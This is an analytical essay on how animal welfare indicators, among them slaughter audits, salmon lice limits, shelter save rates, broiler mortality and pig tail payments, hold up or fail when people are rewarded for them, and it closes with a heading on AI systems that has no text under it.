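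Other evidence makes a real effect more likely. In an earlier trial, 53 flocks whose farmers received tailored advice on preventing pecking had less feather damage than 47 flocks whose farmers did not, so farmers can reduce pecking if they know how. The University of Bristol's *Welfare outcome measures and enhanced management have improved farm animal welfare*, which the university wrote to demonstrate the value of its research, claims that the improvement in feather cover lasted until 2018. The claim rests on unpublished data, but if it is right, fear of the proposed ban cannot be the whole explanation, because the government dropped the ban in 2015. The same document reports 28% fewer lame dairy cows in 2018 than in 2014. Starting the scoring a year later on a randomly chosen half of the farms would have shown how much of these gains the audits produced.

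### When the auditor goes home

A worker can put down an electric prod when the auditor walks in and pick it up again when she leaves. Suppose an auditor spends two days a year at a plant that operates 250 days a year, and workers use the prod on 5% of cattle while she is there and on 40% otherwise. She would report 5%, but the figure for the year would be nearly 40%.

Grandin's results do not show how large this difference is in real plants. From 2003 to 2005, auditors from McDonald's and Wendy's watched more than 6,000 cattle and 3,000 pigs and saw none fall. Good floors and calm handling would produce that result, but so might workers taking extra care on the day of the audit. Workers in the 1996 survey also knew someone was watching them, so observation alone cannot explain the improvement since then. But they had far less at stake in 1996, and the risk of losing McDonald's as a customer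 may have made workers more careful in front of auditors in later years.

Some of the improvements, such as non-slip floors and well-placed lamps, must have lasted beyond the visit. Gentle handling is easier to abandon, particularly when the line is running late. Grandin wants plants to audit themselves between visits and buyers to check on the auditors. She also thinks managers need to accept that anything they do wrong could end up on the internet, now that people carry phone cameras. One plant's own records showed that it stunned an average of over 99.5% of animals with one shot, but it was the best plant and was scoring itself. Unannounced checks are another possible remedy.

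Feather loss is much harder to hide from an inspector, because it results from weeks or months of pecking and a farmer can't reverse it just before a visit. Lameness in a dairy herd is also generally hard to reverse quickly, although a farmer could move his worst cows out of sight. Monitoring may even improve welfare in such cases. Mullan and colleagues cite a trial on dairy farms in which lameness improved even in the control herds, where researchers only monitored the cows. A farmer who expects someone to count his lame cows again next year has a reason to check their feet before then.

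### Why some audits worked better

Large rewards do not explain every success. McDonald's could take away a big part of a plant's business, while a farmer who ignored his health plan lost nothing, but no hen farm could fail an AssureWel audit because of its feather scores. Mullan and colleagues thought a sample of 50 birds was too small to base a pass mark on, so the worst quarter of farms got advice, and assessors checked whether they had broken any of the scheme's other rules. AssureWel is therefore good evidence that measuring animals and talking to farmers can help, but it does not show that feather loss would remain a reliable indicator if farmers' income depended on it.

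Clear wording helps but is not enough. Grandin would ban "properly", "sufficient" and "adequate" from audit standards because people interpret them differently, and the EU's rule for pigs uses both "proper" and "sufficient". But the Dutch requirement to give pigs more than a chain was clear enough, and farmers met it by providing a ball.

The slaughterhouse and hen audits both measured something that had happened to the animals, whereas health plans and chains show at most that someone has provided for them. Just as important, the people under inspection could improve their results fairly cheaply by treating the animals better. Cleaning a stun gun costs little, and hens with good plumage eat less feed, so the egg farmer already had a reason to prevent pecking. The dairy and pig farmers were not in that position. Better entries in the medicine book did nothing for the cows, and the materials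 that were useful to the pigs caused trouble on a slatted floor.

The contrast is uncertain because the two sides rest on different kinds of evidence. The slaughterhouse and hen studies measured changes in animals but could not prove what caused them. The study of English paperwork explains in detail why records might not help, but has no figures on how the animals fared.

Scoring bitten tails instead of checking for toys would not be enough to fix the EU rule, because the easiest way for a farm to get a good score would be to cut the pigs' tails off. De Briyne and colleagues cite research in which a moderate amount of straw more than halved the risk of injurious tail-biting, while docking reduced it by more than three quarters. EU law forbids routine docking, but according to Compassion in World Farming's *Letter to Commissioner Varhelyi on routine tail docking of pigs and enrichment* (2025),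 the Commission said in 2021 that it was normal practice in 26 of 28 member states, a count made before Britain left.

The two exceptions are Sweden and Finland, where *Efforts to Ban the Routine Tail Docking of Pigs* (2019) reports that pigs demonstrably keep their tails. Norway and Switzerland, outside the EU, have almost stopped docking too. In one survey of Swedish pig farmers, 98% used straw. Sweden and Finland also give pigs more space than EU law requires, so straw is not the only reason for their success. In one experiment, undocked pigs needed both straw and extra space to bring biting down to the level among docked pigs in crowded pens without straw. A Swedish farmer who offered only a chain would risk widespread tail biting, and respondents in all four countries said that slaughterhouses record bitten tails. Where farmers dock routinely, offering only a chain is much less likely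 to get them into trouble, because it is harder to notice that pigs have started to chew when their tails are short.

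## Numerical limits that move the harm elsewhere

Displacement occurs when people meet a limit on one number by doing something that harms animals in a way the number does not count. Docking pigs' tails to keep down the number of bitten ones is an example. Displacement can stop welfare from rising, or lower it, even if the number stays accurate. It is easier under a limit on a single number than it was under the slaughterhouse audits, which scored five things at once.

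### Lice limits on salmon farms

Salmon lice are small crustaceans that feed on the skin of salmon and trout in the sea. Norwegian farms release billions of lice larvae a week in autumn and smaller numbers in spring, when young wild salmon (smolts) migrate to sea. Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet's *Forskrift om endring i forskrift om bekjempelse av lakselus* (2017), a ministry amendment to Norway's lice regulation, requires farms to average fewer than 0.5 adult female lice per fish for most of the year and fewer than 0.2 for six weeks in spring.

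Djupevåg, in *Forvaltningsmessig håndtering av telleusikkerhet og automatiske systemer*, a presentation from the Norwegian Food Safety Authority, quotes the regulation's purpose, which is to minimise the harm that lice do to farmed and wild fish and to fight drug resistance in lice. But the strictest rules exist mainly for wild salmon. Moldal, Wiik-Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Norwegian Fish Health Report 2025*, explain that the spring limit is lower to protect smolts. The government also gives each of 13 stretches of coast a green, yellow or red light, based on how many wild smolts die from lice there. Farms may grow in green areas, but the government can make them cut production in red ones. The lice limit is therefore a health limit that also harms the welfare of farmed fish, not a pure welfare target. Lice can kill a wild salmon slowly and painfully, so some harm to farmed fish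 might be justified.

The limit also protects wild fish imperfectly, because it applies to the average number of lice per farmed fish and not to the total. A farm with a million salmon and an average of 0.2 adult female lice per fish has 200,000 of these lice, and a farm twice the size can have twice as many at the same average. In ten of the 13 areas, farms released more lice larvae during the spring period in 2025 than in 2024.

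### From medicines to hot water and brushes

Farmers used to control lice mainly with medicines, but the lice became resistant. The table shows how many treatment weeks farms reported. A treatment week is a week in which a site treated any of its fish, often in only a few pens.

| Year | With medicines | Without medicines |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,983 | 136 |
| 2016 | 2,505 | 1,179 |
| 2020 | 940 | 2,962 |
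| 2025 | 628 | 3,918 |

The 2025 figure for treatment without medicines is the highest on record and 24% above the year before. In many of these treatments, workers first crowd the fish in the pen and pump them into a treatment unit. In thermal delousing, the fish then pass through heated water, commonly at 28 to 34 °C, which removes the lice. In mechanical delousing, water jets or brushes knock the lice off. A third method is to hold the fish in fresh water, which lice tolerate badly. Farms often combine methods, most commonly fresh water followed by heat.

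Moldal and colleagues report that the water used in thermal delousing is hot enough to cause fish pain. Heat works best against lice at the temperatures that are worst for the fish, so a farm that needs a lower lice count has a reason to use hotter water. In a laboratory trial, rainbow trout that spent 30 seconds in water at 26 to 34 °C showed clear signs of stress, most strongly at 32 to 34 °C, and some lost their balance. The Norwegian Food Safety Authority announced a ban on thermal delousing but did not carry it out. In a 2025 survey of fish health staff and inspectors, a third said 33 to 34 °C was the usual temperature when farms used heat alone, down from 41% the year before.

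Mechanical delousing can split fins, tear off scales and make the skin bleed. Injuries and stress also make fish more vulnerable to infection. The Norwegian Veterinary Institute found a higher risk of pasteurellosis, a bacterial disease, at sites that had used thermal or mechanical delousing, but not at sites that had used freshwater delousing.

Some of the harm falls on other species. Farms put wrasse and lumpfish into the pens to eat the lice off the salmon. In 2025 they stocked about 19 million of these cleaner fish and recorded 12.7 million as dead. These deaths count toward neither the lice limit nor the salmon mortality rate.

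### How many salmon delousing kills

About 54.8 million farmed salmon died in the sea in 2025, and Moldal and colleagues put a salmon's risk of dying over the year at 14.2%. The companies that shared their records of the causes ran 408 sites, nearly half the total, and attributed 33.5% of deaths to injuries, 28.1% to infectious disease and 27.4% to unknown causes. The injury figure is not an estimate of deaths from delousing, because it includes other injuries and excludes fish that died of an infection after treatment.

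The survey is more specific but depends on judgement. Of 119 respondents asked to pick the most important problems on salmon farms, 80 named delousing injuries as a cause of death and 83 named them as a cause of poor welfare. Both counts were the highest for any problem on the list. Respondents considered damage by the lice themselves a lesser problem. But the lice might do far more damage if nobody treated the fish, so the survey does not show that the treatment is worse than the parasite.

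The national trend is also inconclusive. The risk of death fell from 16.7% in 2023 to 15.4% in 2024 and 14.2% in 2025, while treatments without medicines rose in both 2024 and 2025. Delousing may have become gentler. A quarter of respondents thought the injuries it caused were less severe than in 2024, and few thought they were worse. Other things also changed. For example, nearly all salmon put to sea in 2025 had received a new vaccine against winter ulcer, a bacterial skin disease.

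Studies have documented well that delousing hurts and sometimes kills salmon, but it is less certain how much of this harm the limit causes. Farmers would treat heavily infested fish even without a rule, and warm seas helped lice multiply in 2025. SalmonBusiness reports in *New fish health report flags climate-driven challenges for salmon producers* that 81% of fish health staff saw a greater need for lice treatment in their regions. But Moldal and colleagues blame the rules for part of the problem, because farms delouse partly to avoid production cuts under the traffic light system. They also cite a survey in which one in three fish health professionals feared losing work if they opposed a farmer's view that the fish needed delousing.

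An exception to the traffic light system shows the same weakness. Farms with very low lice counts can apply to increase production in yellow areas or avoid cuts in red ones. Until September 2023, the conditions set no limit on non-medicinal treatments. They now allow six per fish, but Moldal and colleagues know of no published evidence that six is acceptable for the fish. They looked at 42 sites in western Norway that received the exemption in 2025. These sites averaged 3.8 treatment weeks per production year, compared with 6.1 at other sites in the area, so most probably didn't qualify by delousing more often than their neighbours. But some had lost up to 4% of their fish in an average month, a rate that would add up to about 39% in a year. Moldal and colleagues suggest requiring sites to pass a welfare check that covers survival before they can increase production.

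Farmers can also meet the lice limit without handling the fish. Most survey respondents who had worked with submerged or partly closed pens said these needed fewer delousings than open pens. Such pens cost more and are harder to run, so farmers who only have to meet a lice limit may not buy them while delousing with hot water is cheaper.

### Deaths in another category

Norway's government wants to cut mortality in fish farming to about 5% and has proposed a levy linked to deaths. The levy would charge farms for deaths, which the lice limit does not count, but it would also give them a reason to record dead fish as something else. MojaNorwegia's *The problem of Norwegian salmon returns* (2026) reports a claim by the animal protection group Dyrevernalliansen that farms already put some of the fish that die during production in a category other than "dead".

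The "other" category grew in 2024. According to Fish Farming Expert's *Survival improves but big challenges remain in Norway, warn fish vets*, farms recorded 57.8 million dead salmon that year, down from 62.7 million in 2023, and another 4.6 million "other" losses. Even if all of these other losses had been hidden deaths, the total would have been 62.4 million, slightly below the 2023 figure for dead fish alone. Relabelling deaths as "other" therefore cannot explain the whole improvement.

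Some salmon farms bring slaughter vessels to a delousing to kill weak fish before the treatment, or fish that cannot cope after it. These fish may then count as harvested instead of dead, and Moldal and colleagues report concerns that this hides mortality and makes farms more willing to delouse weak fish. A quick death is probably better than a slow one for a dying salmon, so the remedy is to record these fish separately rather than ban the practice.

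### The 90% benchmark for animal shelters

An American animal shelter can improve its death rate by choosing which animals to admit. Many shelters aim for a live-release rate, or save rate, of at least 90%. Best Friends' *Shelter pet data*, from a charity that promotes the benchmark, gives this formula:

save rate = (live intakes − non-live outcomes) ÷ live intakes

A shelter must reach a save rate of 90% over 12 months to count as "no-kill". Suppose a shelter takes in 1,000 animals a year and 150 die or are put down, so its save rate is 85%. The next year it refuses 60 very sick animals that it would have put down. It now has 940 intakes and 90 deaths, and its save rate is just over 90%. The 60 animals may have died at home or in the street, perhaps more slowly, but the rate doesn't include them.

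Refusing healthy animals instead lowers the save rate. Best Friends supports "managed intake" because it believes a shelter is not the best place for many pets. If the same shelter helps 400 owners to keep healthy animals and deaths fall from 150 to 120, its intake falls from 1,000 to 600 and its save rate from 85% to 80%. The shelter looks worse even though fewer animals have died. Shelter Learniverse, a site for shelter staff, makes this argument and adds that a falling rate can be a sign of better care.

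The formula also leaves out how long animals wait. A dog adopted after a week counts the same as one adopted after two years in a kennel, and a dog still in the kennel at the end of the year counts as saved. A shelter that cannot find a home for a difficult dog could therefore protect its rate by keeping the dog indefinitely, whatever the effect on the dog.

Shelters could raise their rates in these ways, but the arithmetic does not show how often they do. To find out whether the benchmark causes refusals and long stays, researchers would have to follow the animals that shelters turn away and compare lengths of stay before and after shelters adopt the target. The available evidence suggests that shelters have better ways to raise the rate. Social Compassion in Legislation's *Shelter data analysis*, an advocacy group's summary of a study of dogs, reports that adoptions contributed most to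 changes in live release.

*Factors Associated with High Live Release for Dogs* describes a large municipal shelter that achieved a high live release rate without selecting which dogs it admitted. It sent some dogs to foster homes, and those that returned had 70% fewer health concerns than those going out. Partner rescue groups took 2,882 dogs over two years, which saved the shelter an estimated 13,409 days of care, so the rate did not depend on keeping dogs in kennels for longer. The shelter also found homes for about a fifth of the dogs whose owners had brought them in to be put down. The study covers only one shelter, so it does not show whether others could do the same.

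Some campaigners for no-kill shelters doubt the 90% threshold itself. No Kill Advocacy Center's *Defining No Kill* calls it a milestone and says it came from very limited data in the early 2000s. A shelter that takes in mostly healthy puppies could pass 90% even if it puts down animals it could have treated, while one that takes in mostly injured strays might fall short despite excellent care.

### Crowding as a reward for low mortality

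European Union rules for chickens raised for meat require the daily mortality rate to include birds that the keeper culled for any reason, so killing a sick bird does not keep it out of the figures.

The figures matter because they can earn a farmer the right to keep more chickens. The basic limit is 33 kilograms of live bird per square metre. Member states may allow 39 if the farm meets extra conditions, such as keeping ammonia in the air to 20 parts per million. They may then add up to 3 more, for a maximum of 42. The European Parliament's summary calls this last step a "reward system". For the extra 3 kilograms, the European Union's *Criteria for the Use of Increased Stocking Density* require a clean inspection record over two years, the use of official guides to good practice, and low mortality in at least seven consecutive flocks from the house. In each flock, mortality must satisfy:

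cumulative daily mortality < 1% + 0.06% × age at slaughter in days

The mortality limit for birds slaughtered at 40 days is 3.4%. Suppose a house holds 20,000 birds and ordinary losses come to 600, or about 3%. Another 100 birds become badly lame at 30 days. If the keeper culls them, mortality rises to about 3.6% and the run of flocks below the limit ends. If he leaves them and they survive to slaughter, he stays below the limit, but 100 birds spend ten more days in pain.

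Counting culled birds is still the right rule, since a farmer could otherwise cull freely and report almost no deaths. The incentive to delay culling is inferred from the rule and has not been documented in practice. Vets at the slaughterhouse check carcasses for signs of poor welfare, which might expose a farmer who sent many lame birds. But the European Union's *Council Directive 2007/43/EC* (2007) has the owner or keeper calculate the mortality rates sent with each densely stocked flock.

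The reward would be flawed even if farmers kept honest records and culled promptly. Farms with low mortality may keep about 8% more weight of chicken in the same house, but low mortality shows at most that the birds coped at the old density. If the extra crowding makes the birds less comfortable without killing many more of them, the mortality rate will not reflect it.

### Footpad scores in Scandinavia

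Ammonia from wet, dirty litter irritates the skin of chickens' feet and causes sores on the soles. In 2002, Denmark began to score these sores at slaughter and set limits, with sanctions for farmers who exceed them. A farmer with bad scores may have to keep fewer birds in later flocks, so good husbandry here lets him maintain his stocking density but doesn't earn him a higher one.

The Poultry Site's *Temporal Changes and Risk Factors for Foot-pad Dermatitis in Danish Broilers* (2013), a summary of research by Niels Kyvsgaard and colleagues, reports that footpad scores improved in the first few years of the plan. In Sweden, Charlotte Berg found that footpad sores became less common and less severe after a surveillance programme began. She linked the sores to housing, hygiene and management, and concluded that combining surveillance with advice could improve the birds' health and welfare.

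A farmer who wants better scores has to keep the litter dry for weeks, and cannot repair the feet on the day of slaughter. Dry litter also benefits the birds in ways the score does not count, such as giving them something better to scratch in, so any side effects of meeting the limit this way are likely to be good. The improvement in the litter is inferred from the feet, which is reasonable because poor litter was among the risk factors in the Danish study.

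Part of the Danish improvement could be due to lenient scoring. *Inter-rater agreement in visual assessment of footpad dermatitis* compared the official scores for 1,599 feet at one slaughterhouse with those of two independent raters. All three found the same proportion of healthy feet, but the slaughterhouse recorded markedly more mild sores and fewer severe ones. Its highest flock score was 107, while the raters' was 163, so some flocks may have escaped sanctions. Leniency would explain a fall over several years only if it had increased during that time, which a single comparison cannot show. *Evaluation of the Danish footpad lesion surveillance* (2017) noted that nobody had yet investigated how often the scoring system misclassified feet.

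Stocking density had only a minor effect on the Danish footpad scores, so a farmer with dry litter could probably meet a footpad limit even with a crowded shed. The limit gives farmers a reason to look after the birds' feet, but the birds would need some other protection against crowding.

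## Which indicators hold up when they are rewarded

Danish footpad scores are hard to fake because a farmer cannot heal a chicken's feet on the day of slaughter. Researchers who validate an indicator check whether it changes with an animal's feelings, usually in animals whose condition nobody has a reason to hide. They seldom have to consider how easily someone could fake the indicator.

Laboratories, for example, treat weight loss as a sign of suffering. Mason warns that this sign can fail when an animal is less active or its illness fills its belly with fluid. A researcher who knows about these exceptions can allow for them. But if a laboratory earned a bonus for reporting few animals with severe weight loss, it could either treat the animals' pain so that they eat properly again or give them a richer diet that keeps their weight up while they feel just as ill. The study that validated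 weight loss included no animals fed this way, because nobody had a reason to do it, so its result might not apply to the laboratory's animals even if it was correct for the ones studied.

### Five tests, and when to repeat them

In a chapter of *Assessing Animal Welfare* (Mason, Nielsen and Mendl, 2026), Georgia Mason and Michael Mendl describe five ways to validate an indicator of bad feelings. The examples in the table come from Mason's summary.

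| Test | Example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find signs that accompany the feeling in people who report it | Drooling and groaning as signs of nausea in dogs | The animals resemble humans in the relevant biology |
| 2. Expose animals to things they avoid or work to get | Zebrafish stay still and keep to the walls more in tanks they dislike | Animals avoid what makes them feel bad |
| 3. Expose them to something that would have threatened their ancestors' survival or reproduction | Mice that lose their mother too early mouth the cage bars more | Animals evolved to feel bad in such situations |
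| 4. Give them drugs that alter mood | Anti-anxiety drugs reduce the time rats spend in the enclosed arms of a raised maze | The drugs affect the animals' feelings as researchers suppose |
| 5. Compare the indicator with others that researchers have already validated | Facial grimaces accompany tooth-grinding and hunched postures | The older indicators are valid |

An indicator that passes several tests deserves more confidence, because the tests depend on different assumptions. None of the tests involves a reward, so anyone who turns an indicator into a target has to decide which tests to repeat. The choice depends on whether the reward changes the animals or only what people do with them.

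Because a breeding programme changes the animals, the company should repeat tests 2, 4 and 5 on later generations, alongside pigs from an unselected line. If pigs still avoid an unpleasant treatment but no longer cry during it, the breeding has probably made them quieter without making them feel better. Repeating test 1 would not help, because its evidence comes from people, whom the breeding does not change. The company could repeat test 3, but with less confidence in the result each time. Mason and Kitchenham note that an animal's evolutionary past may be a poor guide to what matters to it if it is heavily domesticated, and further breeding could make this problem worse.

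Preparing for an audit doesn't change the kind of animals on a farm. A limp still comes from pain, so the original tests of limping remain sound, but the reason so few cows limp on the day of the visit may have changed. Test 5 is the one to repeat, on the farms that earn the reward, using other indicators that are not rewarded. None of the five tests would detect a farmer who writes down the wrong number, because researchers do the recording in a validation study.

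### When independent evidence stops being independent

Browning defends her method of repeated tests by contrasting it with a long chain of reasoning, which fails if any step is wrong. If a conclusion depends on five steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, there is only a 59% chance that all five are right. Adding separate tests, however, makes a conclusion more reliable. If three unrelated tests would each pass a worthless indicator 10% of the time, all three would pass it only 0.1% of the time.

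Browning illustrates this with an experiment on goats by Elodie Briefer and colleagues (2015). Some conditions gave the goats food or company, while others left them isolated or unable to reach food. The researchers recorded ear positions, calls and heart rates. A sign that responds to both food and company probably reflects how the goats feel, since hunger and loneliness have little else in common. Researchers can then use that sign to test others, though Browning warns that a mistake about the first sign would affect every sign they test against it.

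When money depends on the result, one person can make several signs mislead in the same way. A dealer selling a frightened horse can quieten it, slow its heart and stop it fidgeting with a single injection of sedative. The buyer sees three signs of calm that would normally support each other, but the sedative caused all three. Judging whether several indicators will hold up when rewarded therefore requires checking whether any easy action would improve them all at once.

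### Stress hormones and the case for a few good proxies

Browning and Veit think animal welfare science has already suffered from proxy failure because of its reliance on stress hormones. They say scientists, farm businesses and policymakers all respond to social and economic pressure to show that animals are doing well, and low stress readings are the accepted way to show it. They point to the many studies in which researchers compare hormone levels under different conditions and base recommendations on them without asking what the levels represent.

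They also claim that this pressure made stress markers a worse guide to welfare. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that stress markers should not be relied on alone. The markers do not measure pleasure, whether or not anyone gains from low readings. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* describes physiological stress measures as informative about arousal, and both play and fear can arouse a young pig. Neither point shows that rewarding low readings weakened the link between the markers and stress.

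Browning and Veit propose using a few carefully chosen proxies, each with a direct causal link to a different aspect of welfare. John and colleagues describe adding proxies as part of a "proxy treadmill", in which regulators keep modifying their measures as the old ones fail. Browning and Veit expect the treadmill to stop, because a good set of proxies would make it hard for the readings to diverge from welfare. They give no example of a set that has stayed accurate when rewarded, but the invented pig-breeding programme can illustrate what their claim requires.

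### Adding a second sign to the breeding programme

In the herd where feeling distress and showing it were independent, only a quarter of the inherited improvement in the pigs' scores was a real fall in distress. Suppose the company adds a second sign, such as how long a pig's heart takes to slow down after handling. The company scales it so that one unit of felt distress adds one unit to either sign, then averages the two:

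score = A + (B₁ + B₂) ÷ 2 + (E₁ + E₂) ÷ 2

A is the inherited tendency to feel distress. B₁ and B₂ are the inherited readiness to show it through each sign, and E₁ and E₂ are all the influences on each sign that the pigs do not pass on. As before, the variances are 1 for A, 3 for each B and 6 for each E.

If B₁ and B₂ are independent, so that a pig that is slow to cry may well have a heart that reacts strongly, averaging the two signs halves the variance from B, from 3 to 1.5. A appears in full in both signs, so its variance remains 1. The inherited variance is then 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and A's share of it is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. But if the same trait governs both signs, averaging does not reduce its variance, so the inherited variance is still 1 + 3 = 4 and A's share stays at 25%.

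| What the company selects on | Change in score | Change in felt distress | Share of improvement that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | −1.77 | −0.44 | 25% |
| Two signs with independent expression | −1.49 | −0.60 | 40% |
| Two signs with the same expression | −2.12 | −0.53 | 25% |

The second sign helps a little even when expression is the same, because averaging the two signs removes some random daily variation and makes selection more accurate. But selection also gets better at finding pigs that hide their distress, and the company gets its best scores from the pair of signs that exaggerates most.

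The second sign matters more in the opposed herd, where pigs that felt more distress tended to show less, and selecting on one sign raised felt distress by 0.26. If readiness to show the second sign is unrelated to the other traits, selecting on the average of the two signs reduces felt distress by 0.18. If both signs share the first sign's expression trait, felt distress rises by 0.35, which is worse than with one sign.

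Adding proxies can help, as Browning and Veit argue, but "a few" may not be enough. If the expression traits are independent, half of the improvement would be real with three signs and 75% with nine. If the traits have a genetic correlation of 0.5 with one another, the real share would never exceed 40%, however many signs were used.

Some plausible pairs of indicators would work badly. Counting both cries and struggles adds little, for example, because a pig that freezes when frightened does neither. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* cautions that facial and vocal expressions may have evolved as signals to other animals and may not always match what an animal feels. If a pig benefits from hiding weakness, its face and voice might both hide it. Heart rate is better to pair with cries in this respect, though it also changes with exercise.

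Agreement between two signs is a poor basis for choosing between pairs. The inherited parts of the two signs have a correlation of only 0.25 in the independent case, but a correlation of 1 if expression is the same. A breeder who took close agreement as proof of validity would pick the second pair, which is no more reliable than a single sign. Agreement would be reassuring only if she had another reason to think the signs could not fail together.

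The calculation also covers only one feeling. Browning and Veit want proxies for different aspects of welfare, so a company might use one sign for fear and another for pleasure. That would fill the gap left by stress hormones, but the measurement of each feeling would again depend on a single sign.

### Paying for pigs' tails

A farm can lower its count of bitten tails by docking them, which removes the body part where problems would be visible. Lower Saxony, a German state with a large pig industry, prevented this by paying only for undocked pigs. *Tierwohlmaßnahme des PFEIL* (Bergschmidt 2019) evaluated the payment, which began in December 2015. Farmers received €16.50 per pig for up to 1,000 pigs in each round of fattening, as long as at least 70% had intact tails at all times. They also had to attend training and have a vet inspect the pigs in every round.

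The target is hard to reach on an ordinary farm. In a separate project, researchers followed 2,511 pigs from birth to slaughter on five farms in the state, and an average of 30% still had intact tails at the end. Bedding seems to make a large difference. Among the 54 farms in the payment scheme that gave enough information, 31 of the 36 with bedding reported that at least 90% of their pigs reached slaughter with intact tails, compared with 2 of the 18 without bedding. Bergschmidt points out that farmers who make the effort to provide bedding may also watch their pigs more closely, which could explain part of the difference.

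A farmer could still earn the subsidy without giving pigs material to root in. About two thirds of the subsidised pigs in the survey lived on fully slatted floors, and farms with these floors usually reported that between 70% and 90% of tails were intact. An intact tail is therefore good evidence that other pigs have not been biting it, but weaker evidence that the pig has anything to root in. The count also leaves out bites to the ears, and it does not fall when pigs are too listless to bite.

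The payment may have changed less than its results suggest. Of 59 farms in the survey, 31 (53%) had changed nothing to take part. These included 9 of the 12 organic farms, which could not dock tails anyway, and 22 of the 47 conventional ones. The other farms reported changes that probably helped their pigs. On average, they cut group sizes from 42 pigs to 29 and spent nearly three more hours a week watching the animals, and many provided more to chew. Most also separated pigs that bit others, which protects the victims but may not help the biter.

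Participation was also low, with the scheme paying for 0.8% of the state's fattening pigs in 2017. Farmers had to spend money on the pigs before knowing whether they would reach 70%, and the farmers' union complained that the premium was too low, according to Pig Progress' *German curly pig tail project into next phase*. The union also doubted that the results would carry over to the thousands of farms outside the scheme. That doubt is reasonable, since most farms that joined expected to succeed. This self-selection also limits the evidence about gaming, because the farmers with the strongest reason to cheat may have stayed away.

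The official results should be read with the same caution. In *Hat die Ringelschwanzprämie Erfolg*, a paper from the Lower Saxony state parliament, the government reports that inspectors found about 93% of pigs' tails intact. But this average covers only farms that took part successfully. Some farms dropped out before payment, and their pigs probably had fewer intact tails.

### Where to draw the line

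A threshold of 70% lets a farm with 1,000 pigs qualify when 300 have damaged tails. Bergschmidt quotes D'Eath and other researchers, who consider being bitten worse for a pig than being docked, because the pain is repeated and the wounds can become infected. A farm that stopped docking and only just qualified could therefore have made its pigs' lives worse. Bergschmidt considered the proportion of intact tails at slaughter too low for good welfare, even though every farm had reported at least 70%.

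The threshold also creates the wrong incentives on either side. A farmer with 71% intact tails gains nothing from the scheme by protecting more, while a farmer with 69% could lose the payment over a few pigs. Mason distinguishes between indicators that change gradually as suffering increases, which are best for comparing improvements in care, and indicators that jump at a particular level, which are best for sorting animals into categories. Tail damage changes gradually across a herd, but the scheme uses a threshold to decide which herds qualify for payment.

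When a few tails can decide the payment, people will argue about what counts as intact. Farmers in the survey asked for a clearer definition and some tolerance just below 70%, and EU CAP Network (2023) repeats the call for a better definition. *ELER-Tierwohl* (2023), a farm record form from Lower Saxony's agriculture ministry, requires farmers to count the intact tails themselves and report at once if the share falls below 70%, so a farmer who reports honestly could lose the payment.

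Denmark planned instead to pay farmers 50 kroner for each pig with an intact tail, according to 3tres3's *Denmark to compensate producers for pigs with intact tails*. A farmer would then have a reason to protect one more tail whether 50% or 95% of the herd was intact. However, a payment with no minimum would also go to a farm where half the pigs had been bitten. A sensible scheme might pay per intact tail above a high minimum and advise farms before they stop docking.

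Lower Saxony has since added a resource-based measure. By 2023, each pig of up to 110 kilograms had to have at least 1.1 square metres, and farms new to the scheme had to get individual advice, according to the state agriculture ministry's *Merkblatt T2 Mastschweine 2023* (2023). A farmer who has to provide this space cannot earn the payment by keeping crowded pigs from biting, although space alone does not show that a pig is comfortable. SLA Niedersachsen's *Merkblatt Ferkel* describes a further payment of €5 for each undocked piglet, which matters because some farmers in the survey said that biting was more of a problem among piglets than among fattening pigs.

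### Measures that nobody rewards

A held-out measure is an indicator that someone records but never rewards, to check whether the rewarded one still means what it did. The breeding company could select on cries alone and measure heart recovery in a sample of pigs from each generation, without using the results to choose parents. If readiness to show distress in the heart is independent of the other traits, and the two signs use the same scale, the results would be:

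| Invented herd | Change in cries (rewarded) | Change in heart recovery (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| Independent | −1.77 | −0.44 |
| Opposed | −0.53 | +0.26 |

The scores of the uniform herd and the opposed herd look the same, but the held-out measure improves in one herd and gets worse in the other.

The check is expensive because heart recovery varies widely between pigs. The company would need to measure well over 1,000 from each generation for a rise of 0.26 to be twice its standard error. If distress kept rising at the same rate for five generations, fewer than 50 from each end of the period would be enough, but by then the company would have bred five generations of more distressed pigs. It would also need to keep some unselected pigs in the same conditions to tell whether a change of feed or staff had affected the readings.

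Holding back a good indicator also slows progress. In the independent herd, selecting on both signs reduces felt distress by 0.60 in a generation, while selecting on cries alone reduces it by 0.44. The company gives up about a quarter of the possible progress to keep the second sign as a check. This is probably worthwhile if the company knows little about how its pigs' feelings and expression are related. If earlier experiments have shown that the two signs rarely fail together, the company may do better to select on both and find a third to hold out.

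On farms, it is hard to keep a held-out measure free of consequences. A certifier that pays for intact tails might also check pigs' stomachs for ulcers at the slaughterhouse. If farms with many ulcers then received extra inspections, farmers would have a reason to reduce the ulcer count, and it would no longer be held out. The certifier could avoid this by using the results only to judge the scheme, comparing paid and unpaid farms as groups without telling inspectors which farm had which result. Signs that demand immediate treatment are poor candidates for held-out measures, because a vet who finds an animal in severe pain can't ignore it.

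### Surprise visits and animals' choices

An unannounced check gives farmers less time to hide bitten pigs or change the records. Farmers in the Lower Saxony survey did not object to the principle, but some visits came during the harvest or when the manager was away, and a check could occupy several people for several hours. Each check also covers only one day, so if a farm falls below 70% for a tenth of the year, one visit at a random time has a 10% chance of discovering it, and three visits have a 27% chance. Unannounced checks also don't make it easier to detect suffering in stoic pigs, which show few signs of it whether or not the visit was announced.

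Letting animals choose avoids some of these problems. In *The Science of Animal Welfare*, Dawkins defines welfare as animals being healthy and having what they want, which makes their choices central. Even if welfare is defined by feelings instead, a pig's repeatedly leaving a pen when it can is evidence against the pen, however quiet the pig is. *A functional framework for a comprehensive study of welfare in fishes* describes preferences and willingness to work as central to validating other indicators, on the assumption that animals can weigh their options and choose in their own interests.

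People can still manipulate a choice test. A farm could make its pens look attractive by making the alternative worse, or by raising pigs to fear anything unfamiliar. A breeder could produce pigs that want less. The tests also take time, because the animals have to learn what each option involves.

These drawbacks make choice tests a poor way to score every farm, but the tests are still useful for checking a scheme. Researchers could randomly select a few pigs from farms that earn the tail payment and from farms that do not, teach them to press a panel for straw, and measure how hard they work for it. If pigs from the paid farms worked just as hard as the others, they would probably still lack something to root in, even if their tails were intact.

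## AI systems given welfare measures as objectives

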